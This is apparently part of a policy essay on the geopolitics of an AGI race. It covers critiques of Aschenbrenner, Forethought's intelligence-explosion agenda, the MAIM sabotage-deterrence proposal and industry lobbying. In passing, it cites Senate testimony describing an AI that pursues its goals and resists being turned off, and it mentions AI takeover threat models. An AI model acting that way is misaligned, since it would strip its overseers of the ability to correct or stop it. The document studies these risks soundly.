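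Other readers in Washington drew milder conclusions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, the host reports that Sullivan takes scenarios like "AI 2027" seriously. Sullivan nevertheless favoured managed competition over either an arms race or a grand bargain with Beijing. He had left office before the scenario came out, so his view is not evidence about policy, but it does show that a reader can take the scenario seriously without supporting an arms race.

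### The critique of "AGI realism"

Aschenbrenner argued for what he called "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the people building it must not botch the job. The label annoyed some readers, who pointed out that many self-described realists in American foreign policy want restraint and a balance of power.

In July 2024, *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that by describing a world in which superintelligence belongs to the security services, Aschenbrenner's essay made that world more likely. The post draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who blamed the failure to remove several existential threats in the twentieth century on national securitization, which repeatedly prevailed over appeals to protect humanity as a whole. Rendall's explanation of why international control of the atomic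 bomb failed suggests a limit to this criticism. If disbelief was the obstacle, Aschenbrenner might have changed very little by writing about humanity instead of the free world.

A longer critique of AGI realism appeared on the same forum in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model. The writer, a student of international relations, began with the military claim. The American economy is nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, yet the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war there and lost. Most wars are limited, so political will often matters more than technology. This argument is useful against the idea that better AI wins every conflict, but it leaves open the question of a decisive advantage, which might remove the usual limits on war. The student accepted that such an advantage was possible but thought nobody should be confident of it.

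The second part of the critique is stronger. Governments can choose to securitize only some parts of AI. The student would have them treat the free release of dangerous models, the use of AI in weapons and very rapid jumps in capability as security matters, and leave most AI progress alone. Nuclear policy has long distinguished between types of weapon in this way. On this view, the reaction to DeepSeek was a missed opportunity, because Americans worried that the company was Chinese when they should have worried more that anyone could download its model.

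The student also objected to Dario Amodei's response to DeepSeek. Amodei had argued that if export controls kept millions of chips from China, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, and that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. He was using the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue for denying technology to a rival. International relations scholars have debated for decades whether a world with one dominant power is stable, and the student was struck by how casually Amodei seemed to assume that it would be.

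The critique supported some export controls, did not favor the United States giving up on superintelligence, and admitted that it might already be too late to change the dominant view.

### The authors' replies

Aschenbrenner answered the charge in advance by writing that his main claim about the government project was "not normative, but descriptive". He wished things were otherwise, but he thought superintelligence would be so powerful that the national security state was bound to get involved, and that the only open question was how well it would do so. If he is right, a warning does not cause the project and may give people time to improve it.

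But the same chapter is full of advice. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country "will need" the government to win the race against authoritarian powers, and that of all the options a government project was "the only sane one". Even his forecast could influence the outcome, because he was predicting the behaviour of people who might read it, and an official who reads that a national project is inevitable has one less reason to oppose it.

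"AI 2027" is easier to defend than "Situational Awareness". It too can be defended as a forecast, and it presented racing as a catastrophe. Some critics still blame both texts equally. The notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, list them as scenarios that a speaker says "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help to bring it about by getting people to believe in it. The record in Washington gives little support to this claim about "AI 2027", since Vance already held the views he expressed.

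The commission's recommendation is harder to explain by rivalry with China alone. In 2021 the NSCAI, which also wanted to beat China, told Congress that AI competition was not like the race to the moon. Three years later another advisory body asked for a Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner's essay came out between the two reports, but so did ChatGPT, which far more people in Congress knew about.

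## Forethought's research agenda and the case against silence

"Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" both centre on a contest between the United States and China. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses that contest, but gives far more space to subjects such as bioweapons, the rights of digital minds and who should own asteroids. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and his co-author Moorhouse both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI. They want many more decision-makers to take the intelligence explosion seriously, which is what critics of such talk fear.

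### A century of progress in ten years

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers at a given skill level grow 25-fold a year. If growth continued at anything like that pace after AI matched human research effort, AI would soon be doing far more research than people.

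"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calculates that total research effort would have to roughly double every year to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Its conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped getting larger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. The paper accepts that drug trials and physics experiments would remain slow, but still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. It gives only about even odds to a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Most of its warnings would therefore apply even without such a loop.

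"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster technological progress would affect governments by replaying the last century at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Because people in this scenario don't think any faster, they have less time to make bigger decisions.

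The paper sorts the resulting problems and opportunities under ten headings. One is AI takeover, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cover briefly because others have written about it at length. Rivalry between states comes up under several of the others. If growth itself accelerates, a small lead becomes proportionally larger over time. The front-runner could buy up minerals and sites for power stations, write international rules to suit itself, or reach the resources of space first. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that captured much more of it could dominate the others without fighting them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that autocracies might build factories faster than democracies, and that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent or its leading position might attack while it still could.

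A hawkish reader could find plenty here to justify a race. But MacAskill and Moorhouse say little about secrecy, which Aschenbrenner considered essential. They want to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. Although merging all AGI development into one project might reduce corner-cutting, they warn that it could also put too much power in a few hands.

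### A strong lead, and an offer to share it

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and its allies could "build a strong lead", which would let them take stabilising measures when change was fastest. Although this passage is about slowing down, it is the one most useful to a government that wants to race. Their suggestion is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of spending part of a lead on safety.

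They add a condition he did not emphasise. The leader could keep its lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and wealth with the countries behind it. They think a leader should want such a deal, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is better than an 80% chance of all of it.

Whether that is true depends on how much the last slice is worth. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square root, so each extra slice adds less than the one before. For the leader, a guaranteed 80% is then worth about 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. The weaker side gains even more from a deal, since a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 to it and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. But a leader that mainly wants the power to give its rival orders may value the slice that brings control more than all the rest, and would then prefer the gamble.

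The two sides would also have to agree early, because once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make a promise to share believable, though they hope AI could help.

An older objection to building a strong lead comes from Nick Bostrom, who coined "decisive strategic advantage". His *Information Hazards* (2011) pointed out that secrets may leak faster as the gap between two countries grows. Faster progress by the leader might then bring both countries more destructive weapons sooner without widening the gap. He thought the leader might do best to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable margin.

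MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two other ways to slow the explosion. One is regulation, such as compulsory testing before release, which they think would need international agreement to avoid rewarding countries that don't regulate. The other is to start the explosion sooner. If researchers improve algorithms now, less room remains for a sudden jump later, and the change is spread over more years. That may be sound, but a company that already wanted to move fast could cite it as a safety reason to do so.

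Most of Forethought's proposals for governments are much less dramatic. It wants civil servants to have access to the best AI models, and agencies to pay enough to hire people who understand them. It wants countries to restrict land grabs in space, possibly by requiring the United Nations' approval, and to begin deciding what legal rights digital minds should have. It also suggests agreeing on an event that would mark the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because officials might otherwise get used to each small step and never react. A government could do nearly all of this without believing that anyone would win a race.

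### A one-month pause

In January 2026, MacAskill published a proposal that turned the idea of an agreed starting point into a plan. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists it as "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion". He called it work in progress and did not plan to take it further.

Under the proposal, a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and hold a convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and did not try to steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

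MacAskill expected the objection that a front-runner has no reason to stop. He answered that pausing would make theft, sabotage and attack less likely, and that political leaders might be nervous about a process that could remove them from power. He conceded that a month's pause might be too long if the front-runner was only a few months ahead, and that his plan would not help if takeoff took days.

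The plan would not look neutral from Beijing. MacAskill thought the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", and compared the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he said the Americans had written almost entirely. In a companion piece, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he wanted an international project to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on AGI so that it could slow down. A Chinese official might reasonably ask what would happen to that monopoly after the short term. Still, a public promise to pause gives a rival something to check, unlike a private intention to be careful later.

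Governments might also sign because they did not believe the proposal's premises. One commenter noted that some countries might make large concessions because they expected never to have to honour them.

### Four claims in defence of speaking

MacAskill and Moorhouse say little about whether awareness of the explosion could itself encourage a race. They suggest it might do the reverse, because decision-makers who understood how much wealth was coming might care more about handling the explosion well and less about getting a slightly bigger share. A fuller defence of speaking out needs four claims:

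1. The people who would race already know about the prize.
2. If cautious researchers go quiet, others will describe the prize and leave out the danger.
3. Preparation takes years, so it must begin before anyone can be sure.
4. Talking about the explosion teaches people more about the danger than about the prize.

### How much officials already know

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves cast doubt on the claim that potential racers already know about the idea of an intelligence explosion. They were struck that hardly any important decision-makers had "truly woken up" to it. By contrast, Mitre and Predd wrote in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, a newsletter about their research at RAND, that policymakers and executives worldwide were already confronting the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds humans.

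Both could be right, because an official can know that AGI would be valuable without having heard that AI might rapidly improve itself. Four months before Forethought's paper, a congressional commission had recommended racing to AGI. Two weeks after the paper, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the enemy unable to strike back. Senators could have learned about AGI's potential value from him without reading Forethought's work.

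Researchers cannot easily argue both that everyone who matters already knows about a possible intelligence explosion and that they must keep talking because hardly anyone does. They might reply that the people who would race know and the people who would prepare do not, but in most governments these are the same people, since a president can order either a crash programme or a pause.

Talking about the prize can do harm even if everyone already knows about it. Bostrom called this an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to an idea increases the risk even when the idea is "already 'known'". His example was an enemy who has countless ways of doing damage and does not know which to try. If the enemy's targets publicly worry more about viruses than explosives, they reveal which is more promising. Governments face a similar problem when they choose among technologies. In 2022, Sullivan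 listed AI alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and a researcher who says that automated AI research will decide everything gives officials a reason to prioritize AI over the others.

However, Bostrom's concept covers only true information. A critic who thinks a decisive advantage is impossible is objecting to a mistake, and the remedy is to rebut it publicly, which brings more attention to the subject. Bostrom also did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge. His remark that "one likes to believe" that studying such risks reduces them on balance is more a hope than a finding.

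### What security analysts write about AGI

Silence can also cause harm. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable, as Flyorov did when physics papers stopped appearing in Western journals. He also described a risk to society when a subject attracts cranks, since able researchers then avoid it to protect their reputations and leave it to less careful people.

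If that happened with AGI, security analysts and companies with something to sell would be left to discuss it. Three publications suggest how the analysts would treat the subject.

Mitre's Senate testimony, which summarised a paper he had written with Joel Predd, does include the danger of losing control of AI. He listed five problems: wonder weapons, gradual shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who use AI to build dangerous weapons, AI that acts on its own, and instability caused by the race. Under the fourth, he described a machine that pursues its goals and resists being turned off. He drew on the July 2023 Senate testimony of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about loss of control. So at least one warning from a safety-minded scientist reached a national defence briefing with its meaning unchanged.

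Mitre was also more careful about what the winner of an AI race would gain than the phrase "wonder weapon" suggests. He said that in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. He told the senators that beliefs about a first-mover advantage "could become as critical as the technology itself", because a government might act on a mistaken idea of what its rival could do. The critics make the same charge, and might make it against Mitre himself. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave later that year, he also stressed that solving one of the five problems could make another worse.

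The Perry World House volume, published in September 2025, contains much less about loss of control. In their introduction, the editors discuss miscalculation, cut corners, nuclear deterrence and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but not a machine that escapes human control. One part, "The Problem of Control," is about how states can deter attacks on AGI projects. The only other publication the editors cite there is an article Mitre co-wrote on races between the United States and China.

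The contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, answers that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety, and forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. Without Brundage, the volume would lack its most direct warning against haste, which supports the claim that careful researchers should take part.

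But the other four contributors weaken that claim, because they write about international security and find their own reasons for caution. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, worries more about small groups using it to build weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller warns that leaders may attack because of their beliefs about a rival's AGI, even if those beliefs are false. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. If safety researchers stay silent, those who speak instead may include sceptics about AGI's strategic value as well as enthusiasts.

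The third publication is *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank. CNAS introduces it as a framework for explaining how Washington or Beijing might "gain or lose geopolitical power and influence". That sentence mentions advantage, and the only danger it mentions is losing to the other side. The blurb cites nobody and is poor evidence of what the full report says about loss of control, but it shows that CNAS expects geopolitical advantage to interest its readers more.

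These documents are also a poor test of what would happen if cautious researchers fell silent, because people with similar concerns helped pay for two of them. The donors behind RAND's work on AGI include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. Mitre and Predd, who wrote the RAND paper, also helped edit the Perry World House volume. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, safety researchers and their funders have spoken up for years, and that may be why loss of control appears in a RAND briefing.

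### What cannot wait

The claim that preparation takes years is the easiest to defend. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for several years, so the people who will be in charge during an intelligence explosion may already be in office. A promise to share power is also only possible while neither side knows who will win.

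MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left until advanced AI can help, and they see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for example. MacAskill's convention would delay even some of the most important negotiations until the explosion has started, partly because the signs will be clearer and more politicians will believe them. He expects much of the drafting to happen earlier, as it often does with constitutions. But if doubters will only be persuaded when the explosion begins, years of earlier warnings may achieve less than he hopes.

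The need for time also does not determine which topics to raise. Civil servants can get access to better software, and diplomats can negotiate rules for asteroid mining, without first hearing that the winner of a race might dominate the world. Only a few of Forethought's proposals require telling governments that. One is the offer to share the prize, which nobody can negotiate without mentioning the prize.

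### Which half of the message arrives

Whether people learn more about the danger than about the prize from open discussion depends on who is listening. The prize can be explained in one sentence to someone with no technical knowledge. The danger takes longer to explain, because the listener has to understand why a machine's goals might differ from its maker's and why ordinary testing might not reveal the difference. Bostrom also described an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description provokes reactions that a dry one would not. The Washington Times (2025) used a vivid phrase when it opened its story on Mitre's testimony with RAND warning lawmakers to prepare for "wonder weapons" in cyberspace, although his list included four other problems.

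A small calculation shows how this depends on what officials know already. In the worked example from the section on game theory, only officials who had heard about the prize but not the danger preferred to race, though it was nearly a tie for those who had heard about both. Let k be the share of officials who will learn about the prize even if cautious researchers keep quiet, and suppose that nobody else tells them about the danger. Silence then leaves a share k who want to race. If the researchers speak, every official hears about the prize, but only a share r takes in the danger, so 1 − r want to race. Speaking is better when

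k + r > 1

If only 30% of officials would have heard about the prize anyway, speaking is worthwhile only if more than 70% take in the danger. If 80% would have heard, that threshold falls to 20%. On these assumptions, the case for speaking was weak in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out and few politicians had thought about superintelligence. It became much stronger once AI companies were describing the prize to a wide audience.

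The calculation gives every official equal weight, though one president matters more than a hundred advisers. It also assumes that understanding the danger is enough to change someone's mind. Vance had read a scenario in which an AI race kills nearly everyone and still doubted that the United States could pause if China did not.

### What critics say about taking part

Critics can accept all of this and still object to the setting. A researcher who explains AGI to an armed services committee makes the committee's role in the debate harder to question. Mitre offered his five problems as a way to judge the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. Using them that way would put loss of control on the Pentagon's agenda, but it would also make the problem the responsibility of an institution whose usual work is deterring and defeating enemies.

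Advocates can also make the case for safety in the language of competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. This may be the best way to get officials who want to win to think about safety at all. But officials who accept caution as a way of winning could drop it as soon as it seemed to be losing the country its lead.

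Critics also argue that officials keep what they find useful and discard the rest. The earlier cases partly support them. Manhattan Project scientists' warnings about an arms race had little effect, and the 2024 commission recommended racing to AGI with no plan for controlling it. An official could likewise take the strong lead from Forethought's paper and drop the promise to share. Bengio's warning is a counterexample, but so far it shows only that an analyst passed a caveat on to senators, not that the caveat changed a decision.

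There is little sign that Forethought's paper has moved a government in either direction. In *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, an appeal to donors on Manifund, Forethought listed the influence it thought it had had. It said that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had used its research to rank the world's most important problems, that staff at AI companies were taking its advice, and that a venture capital fund had started because of its work. It also said its researchers had contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which has over a hundred authors. That report is the closest link to governments on the list, because they commissioned it. The list includes no crash programme, secret laboratory, export ban or treaty.

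## The "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal for deterrence

In March 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urged governments not to race for superintelligence. It accepts that superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage, but argues that rivals would sabotage any attempt to get it first. There is no sign that any government adopted this argument. Later strategists mostly kept only the call for restraint or only the threat of sabotage.

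Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which researches catastrophic risks from AI. His co-authors were better known for wanting to beat China. Eric Schmidt had led the NSCAI, which urged Congress to compete hard. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had taken out a newspaper advertisement that January telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". Wanting the United States to stay ahead is compatible with opposing a bid for total dominance, and the paper recommends competitiveness along with deterrence and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

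### Restraint as a matter of national security

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe what a country could gain from superintelligence as dramatically as Aschenbrenner does. They write that the only country with superintelligence could invent "superweapons" and "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", a line Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

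*Superintelligence Strategy* then considers how this looks to the other side. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Russia would be no safer if the Americans lost control of the system. Since the project threatens Russia whether it succeeds or fails, Russia has a strong reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman had already used the danger of an attack on such a project as an argument against racing.

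This is why "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI, which the congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. Such a project relies on China standing by while the United States builds the means to dominate it, or risks everyone's lives in the attempt. It would also be hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most AI laboratories have poor security, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted to move the work to a secure site. But a rival that could no longer watch the project or steal from it might conclude that war was its only option.

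As framing, this is ingenious, because it turns the rival's fear of being overtaken into a reason for the leader to hold back.

### How mutual sabotage would work

The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, each state spies on its rivals' AI projects, looking above all for an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI that does AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most plausible route to dominance.

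A state that sees a rival nearing this point threatens to sabotage the project. If the rival continues, the state escalates in steps. It might begin by secretly corrupting the rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. A government that expects this has less to gain from a bid for dominance, and since both sides can make the same threat, ideally neither tries.

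To maintain deterrence, states would also have to discuss which projects they considered intolerable and gradually replace spying with inspections. They would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. In effect, each government would leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would keep the peace for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

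Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in *TIME* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). But Yudkowsky wanted to stop frontier development everywhere, while MAIM would let it continue as long as no state made a bid for dominance.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also criticized *Superintelligence Strategy* for leaving unclear whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers, and denied advocating attacks. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defended *Superintelligence Strategy* but conceded that it could have been clearer. The commenter read it as forecasting that states can cripple each other's AI projects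 and will want to, and as recommending that they preserve this situation. However, like Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project, a prediction of when states will attack can also influence their decisions, by suggesting when an attack is appropriate.

### Finding the red line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line because a missile attack is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could say which step by an American company crossed the line. Delaney later added, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that the gap between a country's AI and its rival's is the threat. No threshold automatically gives supremacy to the country that reaches it a week earlier. A state watching for a recursion would therefore also need to know how far ahead its rival was.

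Abecassis argues that fully automated research is a poor red line because it comes so late. The rival might have only days or weeks to react, and systems built for ordinary programming would already have many of the necessary abilities. He also finds the paper's case for inspections circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when a threat is justified.

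Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Courts likewise enforce laws that use words such as "reasonable". If all else fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

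The point about precision is persuasive, but the point about time creates a difficulty. They argue elsewhere in the essay that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" AI takes over the research. MAIM requires an intelligence explosion fast enough to leave rivals far behind but slow enough for them to notice and stop it. An explosion lasting six months might meet both conditions. One lasting two weeks would probably be over before any rival had climbed the escalation ladder, and one lasting ten years might not give anyone a decisive advantage.

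### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Sabotage may only slow a project down, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the tampering. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI without stopping it, though he admits the sample is small. In an earlier critique, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

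Retaliation might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point to the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Rehman and his colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability p. Let W be how much better winning is than stopping, and c how much worse a failed attempt is than stopping. The threat deters only if

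p × c > (1 − p) × W

If sabotage works 90% of the time, it deters the leading country only if that country would lose more from a failed attempt than a ninth of what it would gain by winning. If sabotage works half the time, the loss must exceed the whole gain. A government that expects winning to let it dominate the world could value even a ninth of that gain far more than some wrecked data centres. So the belief that winning would be decisive gives a rival more reason to sabotage the leader, but it also makes the leader harder to deter.

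Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without using algebra. Threatening to make a project fail would probably not be enough to deter it, so states would have to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That kind of deterrence tends to be less stable. He would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An earlier line would be easier to monitor, but it would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits.

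Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a rival continues its AI project. Defending against sabotage takes money away from research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push the rival towards safer ones. A rival that refused every demand for inspection would reveal its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, but war is the most obvious one left after sabotage and negotiation have failed.

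### Making preventive attack thinkable

Mazarr mainly worries that neither side would know when the dangerous moment had come. Each would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of doing so.

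Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine. They argue that a state with poor intelligence and no agreed procedure might go straight to missile strikes, while an escalation ladder would give it other options to try first. When Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description better fits a bid for total dominance, which could itself count as an act of war.

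Critics of securitization would object most to what Hendrycks and Khoja say about norms. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training a model is now a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence means, and think governments should. That change would be securitization, because governments would be accepting an attack on another country as an exceptional measure, even though it is meant to prevent a race.

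The likelihood of such an attack depends partly on what leaders believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In MAIM, the trailing country usually threatens the leading one, so the doctrine may address the less likely kind of war.

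According to RAND research quoted in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. "Superintelligence Strategy" makes nearly all of these claims. Clark called the choice between telling policymakers this and staying silent a trap. The RAND finding is a judgement about hypothetical leaders, since nobody has yet fought a war over AGI, but it suggests that a warning can discourage racing and also make an attack more likely.

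### Who took up the restraint and who took up the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts already understand the argument, but they name no official who acted on it. Four months after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, the White House published an AI Action Plan that said it was "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race, as the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were more receptive to deterrence, and list "carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the possible alternatives to racing.

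RAND's later proposals still aim for stability, but without sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also disperse, hide and fortify its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on making the AI industry resilient, and would not change the pace of American progress.

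These plans would undo MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. The disagreement stems from different expectations about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment when a country could gain total dominance. If he is right, a fortified data centre threatens nobody, but if one country could pull far ahead within months, its rival would have good reason to fear such a data centre.

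Other readers paid more attention to the proposal's strikes than to its restraint. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example of hype about military AI and summarises its idea as a window of opportunity for a "disarming preventive strike".

The threat reappeared in August 2026 in Jacob Stokes's CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers. Stokes, a former White House official, recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. According to a *South China Morning Post* article quoted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said at the launch that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank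 Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the proposal was widely criticised as reckless.

The CNAS report is more balanced than the headlines suggest. It discusses loss of control and recommends talks with China that would cover AGI. It also expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, so Stokes could contemplate strikes without being sure that AGI would be decisive. But none of its nine recommendations would have the United States leave its own projects open to Chinese sabotage, which mutual deterrence would require. One of them is to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first.

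The report's summary does not mention MAIM, and Stokes may have reached the idea independently. Military planners can see data centres as targets without a theory of superintelligence. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

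## Company lobbying and the federal "winning the race" policy

By 2018, years before most politicians had heard of AGI, American technology companies were citing a race with China as a reason not to regulate them. In 2025 the federal government made winning that race its official policy, although at least one of its senior AI advisers denied that AGI was near. So the race narrative can persist without talk of an intelligence explosion. But belief in AGI helped create and fund some of the companies that now lobby, so their commercial motives are not entirely separate from that belief.

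### What companies asked for

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how the technology industry used the race narrative from 2017 to 2025. Liu described the findings in *Transformer*, where she compared what companies said about China with what they wanted from the government.

One of her earliest examples is the 2018 Senate testimony of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Senators had summoned him because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. He told them that if they restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged in Tiananmen Square to win favour with the Chinese government. His warning concerned ordinary commercial products and came more than four years before ChatGPT.

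Defence companies used the same warning to find customers. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran his full-page advertisement about the "AI war" in the *Washington Post*, with a link to a five-point plan for winning it.

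This sequence does not prove that the warnings led to the contracts. AI was becoming more useful to armies anyway, and the Pentagon needed little persuading. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

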